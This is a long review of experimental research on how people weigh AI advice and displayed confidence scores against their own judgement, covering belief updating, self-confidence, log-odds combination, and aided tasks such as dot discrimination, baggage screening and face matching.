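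This last clue could mislead someone combining an AI's answer with her own. If the AI's answer looks wrong to her, she may conclude that the AI wasn't very sure of it. If she then weighs this reduced confidence against her own view, she has counted her view twice. A displayed score wouldn't depend on what she thinks of the answer.

In the fifth experiment, Colombatto and Fleming tested whether the machine's apparent confidence came with more influence over people's choices. Fifty-two participants looked for the striped pattern, saw another agent's choice, and could then change their own. They disagreed with the advice on 36% of trials and changed their minds on about 30% of those. Based on the statistical model's coefficient, their odds of changing were roughly four times as high when they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two advisers were equally accurate.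 Participants did not rate the advisers' confidence in this experiment, so they may have followed the algorithm more because they believed it was more accurate.

By contrast, the dermatologists in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues were no more willing to follow an AI's advice than a person's, possibly because they saw how confident the adviser was and so had less to infer from whether it was an AI or a person. The tasks and participants also differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

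People don't assume that machines are more confident than humans at every task. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, participants gave humans and algorithms similar confidence ratings overall. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that the ratings depended on how good people thought the machine was at the task, and they tested this in their seventh experiment. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In the next phase both were right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident, at 59 against 55. Beliefs about accuracy therefore affect how confident an AI seems, although here a 25-point difference in past accuracy produced a difference of only about 4 points in perceived confidence.

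*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations that 301 people saw from a language model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How slowly beliefs about accuracy change

People seem to be slow to correct mistaken beliefs about an AI's accuracy as they gain experience with it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant for three tasks, with ten trials of each. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. It displayed no confidence scores. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

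The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. In their version of the rule, a starting belief counts as a certain number of imaginary earlier trials. Someone who starts at 70%, with a belief worth nine such trials, should drop to 63% after one wrong answer or rise to 73% after one right answer. The participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have (0.52 of the required step), so this person would drop to about 66% after a wrong answer. After ten grammar questions with three right answers, the same person should be at 49% but would still be at about 59%.

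Biswas and colleagues worked out how firmly each person held their starting belief by asking how it would change after one right or one wrong answer. People's beliefs changed about half as much as their own predictions implied. Many predictions were inconsistent, and the strictest analysis could use fewer than half of the trials. Looser rules for including data gave similar estimates, between 0.47 and 0.49, where 1 would mean that beliefs changed as much as the predictions implied. Noise in the predictions would also push the estimate below 1, so the true shortfall may be somewhat smaller.

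Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those whose estimates were ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates about three points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable if people think that a system's skill at one task is a clue to its skill at another. Here it was misleading, because the assistant that did well with pictures got most of the grammar questions wrong.

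People appeared to learn better in the dot experiment, but they had five times as many trials on a single task and a score that nearly revealed the answer. They also only had to say whether the AI was right, which someone can do correctly even with a rather inaccurate estimate of the probability.

Confident mistakes may be an exception to slow learning. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five miscalibrated answers lowered people's trust over many later interactions, and confident wrong answers notably damaged it. When the scores were off for only one type of input, people lost trust in the AI for that type. In the dot experiment, too, the baseline for the overconfident AI moved faster after wrong answers (a learning rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29). After a run of confident errors, users may therefore keep discounting a system's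 scores even once an engineer has recalibrated it.

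## How a person's own confidence affects the use of AI advice

When a person disagrees with an AI, her self-confidence (how likely she thinks her own answer is to be right) matters as much as the AI's score. On a yes-or-no question, adding the log-odds of the two confidence levels means siding with whichever is more confident, if both answers are equally common and the evidence is independent.

A radiologist who is 70% sure that an X-ray is clear should defer to a calibrated AI that reports 80% confidence that disease is present, but she should keep her answer if she is 85% sure. This only works if her own confidence is also calibrated.

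### The confidence gap

People seem to follow a rough version of this rule. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) cite their experiment published in 2022, in which people decided whether to rely on the AI based on the gap between its confidence and their own. They were more likely to adopt the AI's answer when it was confident and they were not.

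Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, studied how people's confidence in an AI and in themselves changed as they solved chess puzzles with its help. Participants saw the AI's suggested moves without a confidence score, so the experiment could test the effect of their own confidence but not the effect of a score from the AI. The published data, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, cover 100 people and 30 puzzles. According to a summary by Li and colleagues, people accepted the AI's suggestions more often when their self-confidence was low.

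In a 2023 study by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, 135 people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, and rated their own confidence as low, medium or high. About half then saw the AI's confidence in each category as a shade of green, while the rest saw only its top answer. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less often they changed it.

Showing people the confidence scores of the most accurate of three AIs cut their odds of switching answers by 30% and raised their odds of a correct final answer by 14%. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the scores let people see when the AI was unsure and keep the answers they were confident in. Showing the least accurate AI's scores raised the odds of switching by 56% and cut the odds of a correct answer by 23%, perhaps because those scores were badly calibrated. But the display's shading also revealed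 the AI's second and third choices, so the confidence scores may not explain the whole effect.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 participants solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer without a confidence score, and could then change their own answer. Each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42% (95% confidence interval 25% to 55%). If someone with a confidence of 3 adopted conflicting answers half the time, they would adopt 37% of them at a confidence of 4 and 25% at 5.

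This exploratory analysis covered a small group, but the participants had reason to doubt themselves. On their own, they solved 37% of the puzzles, with an average confidence of 3.66 out of 5. The screen showed them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they solved 49.8%, and their confidence barely changed.

People are also right more often when they are confident, so they could be responding to the quality of what they saw rather than to their confidence. Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (*What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change of mind*, 2024) tried to separate these explanations. Fourteen participants judged which of two clouds of moving dots was drifting closer to vertical. They said whether they were sure, saw a partner's answer, and could then change their own. The table gives the share of disagreements in which they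 switched.

| First answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 15% | 23% |
| Not sure | 61% | 65% |

When participants disagreed with their partner, whether they switched to its answer depended far more on how sure they felt than on whether they were right. Their confidence was somewhat informative, since the averages in the paper imply that about 83% of confident answers were right, against 64% of the others. But the researchers had programmed the partner to be right 90% of the time. If its errors were unrelated to the participants', it would have been right in almost two thirds of its disagreements with confident participants. Confident participants switched in only about a fifth of these disagreements.

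Participants were led to believe that their partner was a person in some blocks and a machine in others, but its programmed accuracy was the same in both. They changed their answer in 54% of disagreements with the machine and 35% of those with the supposed human. They also felt sure slightly less often in the machine blocks (59% of trials against 63%), although their first answers were no less accurate. The partner was so accurate that deferring to it improved participants' final accuracy, which was 87% with the machine and 82% with the supposed human.

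### Whether to revise, and by how much

Vodrahalli and colleagues argue that people who see conflicting advice first decide whether to use it and then, separately, how far to move their answer towards it. Besides the dermatologists, they tested members of the public on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. They counted an answer as revised if the person moved the marker by at least the width of its knob, 3.5% of the scale. People revised their answers in 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task and the supposed adviser.

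The label on the advice affected whether participants revised their answers, but had no significant effect on how much they changed them once they decided to revise. Participants saw identical advice under a picture of a person or a computer. For paintings, they revised 52.3% of the time when they thought the advice came from an AI and 46.0% when they thought it came from people. For sarcasm, which most of them thought people were better at, they revised 34.0% of the time for the AI and 39.8% for people.

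Self-confidence affected both steps, and it mattered more than the adviser's confidence. An increase of one standard deviation in a person's own confidence lowered the odds of revising by about 44%, while the same increase in the adviser's confidence raised them by about 24%. For dermatologists, the figures were 41% and 30%. These figures are not directly comparable to the similar 42% from the visual puzzles, which is for one point on a five-point scale rather than one standard deviation. More experienced dermatologists were also less likely to revise. Part of the effect of self-confidence comes from the scale itself, since someone whose marker is already at the end cannot move it further when the advice agrees.

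The second step is harder to interpret. Vodrahalli and colleagues report that people who were sure of their answer changed it less. But they measured change in the direction of the person's first answer, so a loss of certainty counted as negative. Their negative coefficient for self-confidence could therefore also mean that, among people who revised after the AI contradicted them, the most confident lost the most certainty. A much larger experiment found that pattern directly.

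### What people do with advice in words

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 160 photographs of faces to each of 377 people in the United States. Half of the faces belonged to people over 21. For each photograph, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's advice, and could then revise their estimate. The advice was either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", without a number. One randomly chosen estimate, from before or after the advice, determined each participant's chance of a $6 bonus, so honest estimates gave them the best chance at both stages. The data included 60,252 pairs of first and final estimates, after excluding rounds that ran out of time.

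On average, people moved 7.0 percentage points towards the advice. They did not move at all in 78.6% of cases, and 32 people never moved. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, where a view counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. The AI was right on 76.3% of the faces, so most people would have done better by copying it.

People who had put the probability that someone was over 21 at 90% or more changed it by an average of less than one percentage point after the advice "More likely Over 21" confirmed their view. The largest changes came from people with equally strong views that the advice contradicted. Those who had given a probability of 10% or less raised it from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%. When the first estimate was only slightly on the opposite side of 50% from the advice, the average change was about 8 points.

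Adding log-odds predicts a quite different result. The AI labelled about 82.5% of the over-21s and 30% of the under-21s as over 21, so an "over 21" label should multiply the user's odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75, if the AI's errors are independent of the user's. A user who starts at 45% should then move to 69%, while a user who starts at 2.5%, which implies much stronger evidence of their own, should move only to about 7%.

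Kovach and colleagues found that a partial-adjustment rule, which they call weighted inertial updating, describes the average behaviour better. The user treats "More likely Over 21" as ruling out any view below 50%. If her view is already at 50% or above, she leaves it alone. If it is lower, she moves part of the way to the threshold:

new view = old view + AI weight × (threshold − old view)

With an AI weight of 0.2 and a threshold of 50%, a view of 10% rises by a fifth of its 40-point gap from the threshold, to 18%. A view of 45% rises by a fifth of its 5-point gap, to 46%, and a view of 70% does not change. An AI weight of 0.56 best fitted the participants' average behaviour.

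This simple version cannot fully explain the results. Accuracy rose, so some people must have changed their answers. But under this rule, someone below 50% who moves only part of the way to 50% stays below it, so the advice could never change her answer from under 21 to over 21. A second version of the rule fits the thresholds to the data. The best fit was 68% for "More likely Over 21" and 41% for "More likely Under 21", with an AI weight of 0.41. The table applies each rule to typical first views, using the rates and fitted values in the paper.

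| Advice | First view | Actual final view | Adding log-odds | Partial adjustment, 50% threshold | Partial adjustment, fitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 21 | 2.5% | 31.8% | 7% | 29% | 29% |
| Over 21 | about 45% | about 53% | 69% | 48% | 54% |
| Under 21 | 97.6% | 77.6% | 91% | 71% | 74% |

A log-odds rule with adjustable weights, like the one from Agarwal and colleagues, captured 42% of the predictable variation in people's average revisions. The simple partial-adjustment rule captured 91%, and the version with fitted thresholds captured 95%. Kovach and colleagues estimate that the weighted log-odds rule better describes about a third of individual participants, while partial adjustment with personal thresholds better describes the other two thirds.

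Participants who reported more confidence in their first views in a survey afterwards had given the AI less weight. Each extra point of confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 went with an AI weight 0.0028 lower, and the average weight was 0.34. This is compatible with the finding that the most extreme opposing views moved furthest, because the survey compares people, while the distance a view moves also depends on how far it was from the threshold. At a first view of 10% and a threshold of 50%, a less confident person with an AI weight of 0.4 moves 16 points, and a more confident one with a weight of 0.3 moves 12. Someone who starts at 45% is only 5 points from the threshold, so she would move less than either of them even with a weight of 1.

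The same distinction explains why confident people in the other experiments rarely switched answers. Someone whose estimate of the chance that the person pictured is at least 21 rises from 2.5% to 31.8% still answers "under 21", while a much smaller rise, from 45% to 53%, changes the answer. A researcher who counted only switches would conclude that confident people ignore advice that contradicts them, but one who measured only the size of the change in their estimates would conclude that they respond to it most.

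A large move away from near-certainty may be reasonable, because much of that certainty was unjustified. About 14% of first views fell between 96% and 100%, from people who were right on only 61.8% of faces. If, for example, a quarter of the faces rated at 2.5% really were over 21, the correct final view after "More likely Over 21" would be 48%, and people who stopped at 31.8% would still have moved too little. Kovach and colleagues suggest that advice contradicting people's first view may draw their attention or make them reconsider, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

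It is also unclear how far the rule applies to numerical scores, because the advice contained none. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data from Agarwal and colleagues, where the AI did give probabilities, and found suggestive evidence of the same pattern.

### Grading an adviser without feedback

Half of the participants in the face experiment read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and the other half got no information about its accuracy. The two groups revised their answers in much the same way, and at the end they estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% and 67% on average. None of them had learned the correct ages, so they may have based these estimates on how often the AI agreed with them, which was 62.5% of the time.

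Agreement is a reasonable clue when the two sides' errors are independent. If a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b* on a yes-or-no question, then

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of cases and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. The better adviser agrees with her more often, but both seem less accurate than they are because she blames them for disagreements caused by her own mistakes.

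Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people judge advisers more accurately by taking their own confidence into account. If someone is 95% sure of her answer and the adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong. If she is only 55% sure, the disagreement is almost no evidence against the adviser. She therefore rates an adviser highly if the adviser agrees with her mainly when she is confident, even if she never learns the right answers. With this method, she can even discover that an adviser is more accurate than she is.

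The researchers tested the idea in three experiments with simulated human advisers, not AIs. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which had more, and rated their confidence. They then heard an adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Some participants heard a tone after each wrong final answer, while others got no feedback on individual answers.

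In the first experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' own errors. Whether or not they got feedback, people moved further towards the opinions of advisers who were more accurate, and of advisers whose confidence better matched their accuracy. People clearly learned something useful about the advisers without feedback, but with 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from it.

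The second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, and another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. The second adviser agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong than when she was right. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on agreement, and accuracy had no detectable effect. Their revisions depended on both, but more on agreement. Even participants who got feedback put some extra trust in the advisers who agreed with them more often.

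The third experiment tested confidence more directly, with three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often. When a participant's first answer was correct, one adviser agreed 80% of the time if the participant was confident and 60% if the participant was unsure. Another did the reverse, and the last agreed 70% of the time either way. Participants who received feedback gave their highest ratings to the adviser who agreed more when they were unsure, which makes sense because agreement is most useful then. Those without feedback gave their highest ratings to the adviser who agreed more when they were confident, but that adviser's lead over the one with the reverse pattern was not statistically reliable. Pescetelli and Yeung's model had predicted that, without feedback, the adviser who agreed more when participants were unsure would be rated lowest, but this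 did not happen.

If people judge AIs in the same way, a user without feedback will tend to trust an AI that shares her mistakes. Such an AI gives her the least new information. A more independent system will contradict some of her confident errors, and each time she may trust it less even though it is right.

### When the AI's confidence affects the person's

Comparing your own confidence with an AI's helps only if the two contain separate information. Li and colleagues tested whether people's self-confidence stays separate from an AI's confidence once they have seen its scores. Their 270 participants predicted people's incomes in three rounds of 40 questions, first alone, then with an AI, and then alone again. The AI answered 80% of its questions correctly, with an average confidence of 80.4%. On their own, participants answered about 64% correctly.

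In the second round, participants still stated their own answer and confidence on each question before seeing the AI's. Even so, their average self-confidence was closer to 80.4% than in the first round, with some people becoming more confident and others less. Most of the change lasted into the third round, after the AI was removed. It made no clear difference whether the AI advised the participant, had an equal say in the decision, or made the decision while the participant watched.

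Feedback on each answer weakened the effect, probably because it reminded people of their own accuracy. But every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence, and no comparison group worked without an AI. Some of the convergence could therefore reflect people returning to their usual ratings after unusually high or low ones in the first round. A stronger test would give every group an equally accurate AI but vary the AI's confidence between groups.

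Moving closer to the AI's level of confidence made most participants more overconfident. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI. Before they worked with the AI, the more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). During and after that round, the correlation was close to zero, so self-confidence had become a poorer guide to who was likely to be right.

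An AI can also change people's self-confidence without showing any score. In the chess experiment, the AI was right on either 80% of the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the last 10, or the other way round. Li and colleagues report that when the AI's accuracy fell, people's self-confidence also fell. Bad suggestions led to more wrong final moves, and the negative feedback on those moves made people doubt their own ability because they took some of the blame for the AI's mistakes.

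People who judge their own accuracy well should gain more from an AI, and some evidence suggests they do. Among participants in the income study who had the AI as an adviser, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence rejected more of its correct answers and had lower final accuracy. The correlations were modest (0.34 and −0.22) and don't show which caused which. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2025), as described by Kovach and colleagues, tested the idea more directly, using the same photographs of faces. The AI helped less able participants more. Among people of equal ability, how much it helped depended on how well they knew their own ability. This is one reason researchers have tried training people to judge their ability better.

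Kovach and colleagues point out that overconfidence can do damage twice, by making a person's first view too extreme and then by reducing the weight they give the AI. Suppose two people are each right on 62% of faces and work with an AI that is right on 76%, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Both follow whichever side is more confident. One knows her accuracy and treats each of her answers as 62% likely to be right, so she sides with the AI in every disagreement and ends at 76% accuracy. The other believes she is right 90% of the time, so she keeps her own answer in every disagreement and stays at 62%.

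## Laboratory tests of how people combine sight and AI ratings

The formulas for combining two sources predict how well a person and an aid should do together, and experimenters can compare that prediction with people's actual scores. The dot experiments that Bartlett and McCarley published in 2017 began a series of such tests. Volunteers judged the orange and blue dots with and without the aid. The experimenters presented the task as sorting mineral samples. They told volunteers that the aid tested each sample's chemistry and was right 93% of the time, and that they were free to disagree with it.

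On each aided trial, the aid's answer and a number, such as "Orange 2.14", appeared for a second before the image. The image stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, and she immediately learned whether she was right. Each person completed 100 trials alone and 100 with the aid, after practising both.

This design removes several good reasons for giving an aid little weight. The volunteers knew how accurate the aid was and got feedback on every image. A computer drew the aid's evidence at random from a bell curve for the correct colour, not from the dots themselves, so an unusual cluster of dots could not mislead both the person and the aid. This avoided the overlap that makes the radiologist's case so complicated.

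The number beside the answer gave the strength of the aid's evidence as a distance from the point where orange and blue were equally likely, not as a percentage. Volunteers knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Because the aid had a d' of 3, multiplying the number by 3 gives the log-odds that its answer was correct. "Orange 2.14" therefore meant a 99.8% chance that the aid was right, while ratings of 0.5 and 0.2 meant 82% and 65%.

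Forty people took part in the first experiment, and the analysis left out four whose unaided d' was below 0.5. With the aid, the hit rate (the share of mostly orange images that people called orange) rose from 0.82 to 0.90, and the false-alarm rate fell from 0.14 to 0.10. Accuracy rose from about 84% to about 90%, but people would have scored 93% by copying the aid.

In the second experiment, 37 new recruits saw the aid's answer without the number. With the aid, their hit rate rose from 0.83 to 0.89 and their false-alarm rate fell from 0.13 to 0.08. The aid raised d' by 0.55 without the number and by 0.48 with it, which was not a measurable difference. A third experiment, with 36 more recruits, brought the number back and added a running score, with five points for each right answer and minus five for each wrong one. The aid raised d' by 0.58, so the points, which could not be exchanged for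 money, did not clearly help.

These groups were too small to show that the number was useless. The 95% interval for the difference between the first two experiments includes a benefit of up to 0.27 in d'. Using the number perfectly would have raised d' by only about 0.31 over using the bare answer perfectly. But the volunteers' d' was 1.0 below the best possible, and they could have made up much of that difference with very little arithmetic.

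Bartlett and McCarley suggest a simple rule in which people follow the aid when its number is high and otherwise decide alone. For a volunteer who is right 84% of the time, the best cutoff is about 0.55, where the aid is also right 84% of the time. If she judged the roughly 15% of images below that cutoff herself and copied the aid on the rest, she would be right on nearly 96% of all images. Even with a badly chosen cutoff of 1.0, she would be right on about 95%. The researchers suspect that volunteers ignored the numbers to avoid the effort of reading and remembering them.

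### What the volunteers might have been doing

Many different habits could lead people to fall short of the ideal, so Bartlett and McCarley calculated how well people would do under several possible strategies. In the simplest, whichever of the volunteer and the aid is more accurate decides. A volunteer who is less accurate than the aid copies it every time, and the pair does exactly as well as the aid. In the coin-flip strategy, the volunteer settles every disagreement with the aid at random.

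Probability matching falls between the two. She defers to the aid in 93% of disagreements, matching its 93% accuracy. People often behave like this when they guess random outcomes. If a light turns red 70% of the time, many people guess red about 70% of the time, although they would be right more often if they always guessed red.

Unlike these strategies, the ideal policy for using an aid's plain yes or no takes account of how clear the image was. The volunteer shifts her cut-off towards the aid's answer and overrules it only when the dots are clear enough. Researchers call this the contingent cut-off strategy. In the "sluggish" version, she shifts her cut-off in the right direction but not far enough.

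The table applies each strategy to the earlier example of a volunteer with a d' of 2, who at first disagrees with the aid on about 204 of 1,000 images. The figures for the sluggish version use the average shift the researchers estimated for their volunteers.

| Strategy | Times she overrules the aid | Times she is right to do so | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better party decides | 0 | 0 | 93% |
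| Probability matching | 14 | 4 | 93% |
| Ideal cut-off shift | 35 | 25 | 95% |
| Sluggish cut-off shift | 99 | 45 | 92% |
| Coin flip | 102 | 28 | 89% |

Across all three experiments, the volunteers' d' was closest to the prediction of probability matching, 0.11 below it. It was 0.29 below what they would have achieved if the better party had always decided, and 0.27 above the coin-flip prediction. (The real group averaged about 90% correct. A varied group tends to score lower than one typical member, so the table is a guide to how the strategies differ rather than a forecast.)

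A volunteer's strategy cannot be identified from accuracy alone. Probability matching and a sluggish cut-off give nearly the same score, although a volunteer would overrule the aid 14 times under one and about 99 times under the other. Bartlett and McCarley therefore measured bias, or how strongly people leaned towards orange or blue after each answer from the aid. Probability matching predicted more than three times the bias that the volunteers showed, and the ideal cut-off shift predicted more than twice as much. The coin-flip prediction came closest on bias but was too low on accuracy, and no strategy with a fixed rule matched both measures.

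The sluggish cut-off gave no fixed prediction, because "not far enough" could mean any amount. When the researchers estimated the shift from the data, it averaged 0.54 after one answer and 0.60 after the other, compared with an ideal of 1.19. The volunteers behaved roughly as if the aid were right 78% of the time rather than 93%. In the log-odds model that Agarwal and colleagues used for radiologists, this corresponds to giving the aid's evidence about half the ideal weight.

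One other account fitted the results equally well. It assumes that each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, but that the share differs from person to person. To match the data, these shares had to be spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley find it hard to believe that people have no common tendency, so they lean towards the sluggish cut-off. That explanation also fits findings from detection tasks without an aid, where people adjust their cut-off too little when signals become more common or the payoffs change. If it is correct, the volunteers' problem had little to do with distrust of machines.

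The two accounts differ on the role of confidence. Someone who adjusts their cut-off too little will overrule the aid mainly when the image looks clear to them, while someone who defers to the aid at a fixed rate will overrule it equally often however clear the image looks. The experiments on self-confidence favour the cut-off account, since people who felt sure of their first answer were much less likely to switch.

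People may sometimes adjust their own judgement in light of an aid's answer and sometimes copy it. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) gave people an easier or harder task in which they judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present. The best-fitting model assumed that people choose at random on each trial between shifting their cut-off for reporting a signal and a second strategy that includes copying the aid. If so, people lose some accuracy by using the aid's answer too little, and some by ignoring good evidence of their own on other trials. The task used numbers instead of images, so people judging images might mix the strategies differently.

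### Other ways of showing the rating

Volunteers may not know how to use a rating such as "2.14". Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, tested this explanation with the same dots and another 93% accurate aid. In two experiments, the aid gave its rating as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a third, it gave its confidence in words, either alone or with a visual display.

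A likelihood ratio shows how many times better the evidence fits the aid's answer than the alternative. When both colours are equally common, a ratio of 39:1 means the aid has a 97.5% chance of being right. Volunteers would need this ratio for the log-odds calculation, and a confidence percentage is even more familiar. Yet performance was similar in all five formats and again matched some of the least efficient strategies. The poor results in 2017 were therefore not mainly due to volunteers being shown an obscure number.

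This need not conflict with the census experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which people followed the AI more often when its confidence was high, because people can respond to a score and still gain nothing from it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two plans for sending uninhabited vehicles on missions. An automated adviser recommended the right plan 75% of the time. For about half of the students, it also labelled each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

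When the label showed that the adviser was only somewhat confident, the students took longer and rejected more of its wrong recommendations, but also more of its right ones. Overall, students who saw the labels did no better than those who didn't. Suppose that recommendations with the lower label are right 60% of the time. A user who becomes warier of all of them, without getting better at spotting the bad ones, rejects three more good recommendations for every two more bad ones.

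Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots' decisions about icing. Pilots who saw how the system's confidence changed from case to case were less likely to follow its advice when it was wrong than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

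The volunteers in the dot experiments could have reacted the same way. Bartlett and McCarley compared overall performance with and without the number, which would not reveal whether people overruled low ratings more often than high ones. Students in the vehicle task compared the vehicles' listed capabilities instead of making a perceptual judgment, so they had more to check than someone glancing at a square of dots.

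### Bags and faces

The evidence so far suggests that people use an aid less well in a task that resembles real work than in the artificial task of judging coloured dots. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) describes three experiments in which people searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife. The aid was again right 93% of the time and gave a plain answer in words. Participants' performance was closest to that of the coin-flip strategy, a lower level than volunteers reached in the dot experiments. It changed little with how common the knives were or whether the aid answered before or after the image appeared.

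Training may reduce the benefit of an aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, average d' was 2.31 for certified screeners and 1.32 for novices. Novices with an aid detected significantly more than novices without one, while screeners performed about the same with or without it. The difference between the two groups' gains just missed statistical significance. Screeners also had less to gain from the aid, so the result does not show that they used it less well.

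In a typical face-matching test, a person sees two photographs of strangers and decides whether they show the same individual. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave people answers from a simulated automated facial recognition system (AFRS). In five experiments, people given these answers consistently did worse than the system alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the data and found that the results were closest to the least efficient strategies they tested.

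Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested whether seeing a real recognition program's similarity ratings helps people match faces. Seventy-five people each judged 160 pairs of faces. On half of the pairs they saw only the program's answer, "match" or "mismatch", and on the other half they also saw its similarity rating as a percentage. The program was right on about 92.5% of the pairs. Seeing the percentage raised people's accuracy by 1.13 points, and all of the improvement came from pairs on which the program was right.

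The program's percentage measured similarity, not confidence. It called a pair a match when its similarity was at least 60%, so 62% meant a barely convincing match, 58% a barely convincing mismatch and 25% a clear mismatch. The program's wrong answers tended to have similarities close to 60%, so readers could use the percentage to tell when an error was more likely, but only if they judged it by its distance from 60%. A reader who took 58% as moderate support for a match would have missed that the program had judged the pair a mismatch.

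People were 29.2 points less accurate on pairs that the program got wrong, which Kokje and colleagues interpret as substantial over-reliance. However, even ideal use of an aid can produce a large drop. In the dot task, a volunteer with a d' of 2 who made ideal use of the 93% aid would be right on about 99% of images when the aid was right and only about 38% when it was wrong. She would repeat most of the aid's mistakes because she could not tell them from its correct answers.

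The participants in the face experiment also rejected some of the program's correct answers, and as a group they did no better than the program alone. Still, 26 of the 75 beat the program's accuracy when they saw only its answers, and 33 did when they also saw the percentages. The program made only six mistakes in each set of 80 pairs, so luck could account for some of these cases. But people also differ widely in their ability to match faces, and an average shortfall does not mean that everyone would do better by copying the program.

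### Why a better aid is harder to use well

Most of the aids in these experiments were right more than 90% of the time. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people used aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% accurate. Only the two more accurate aids improved their performance, but people still fell well short of the best result possible with those aids. They came closest to the best possible result when using the 60% aid.

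Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, explains that this is because the ideal strategy comes closer to ignoring an aid as the aid gets less accurate, not because people use poor aids skilfully. Someone who gives every aid too little weight therefore loses almost no accuracy with a poor aid but a lot with a good one. The table shows this for a volunteer with a d' of 2 when the aid gives only its answer.

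| Aid's accuracy | Ideal use of the aid | Half the ideal cut-off shift | Ignoring the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 84.1% |
| 85% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 84.1% |
| 96% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 84.1% |

A volunteer who ignores the 60% aid completely scores only half a point below the ideal. With the 96% aid, a volunteer who shifts her cut-off half as far as she should makes about five errors in 100 images instead of three or four, and does worse than the aid alone. She makes the same half-sized shift in every row, but her use of the aid looks efficient to the researcher in the first row and inefficient in the last. When the aid is poor, a result near the ideal is therefore weak evidence of good judgment.

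Task difficulty matters in a similar way. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, published online in November 2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 people. Every group fell short of the ideal cut-off shift, which reduced accuracy substantially. The shortfall was largest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task.

Giving the aid's evidence half weight on the log-odds scale would explain the effect of reliability but not the effect of difficulty. With a 93% reliable aid, half weighting would lower accuracy by about two percentage points whether the volunteer's own d' is 2 or 1. When she can barely tell the colours apart, her own log-odds are usually close to zero, so even half of the aid's evidence is enough to determine her answer for most images.

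If she shifts her cut-off by the same distance however clearly she sees, the loss grows as she sees less clearly. If she always moved it by 0.57, the average in the 2017 experiments, she would be right on 92% of images with a d' of 2, against an ideal of 95%. With a d' of 1, she would be right on 83%, against an ideal of 93%. This matches the researchers' conclusion that people fail to rely more on an aid when it improves or when their task becomes harder.

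Kokje and colleagues found a similar lack of adjustment in another of their face-matching experiments. They told 94 people that the AI was right 95% of the time or 70% of the time, or told them nothing about its accuracy. The true figure was about 93% in all three conditions. People's final accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions, although they tended somewhat to dismiss the AI's correct answers when they believed it was only 70% accurate.

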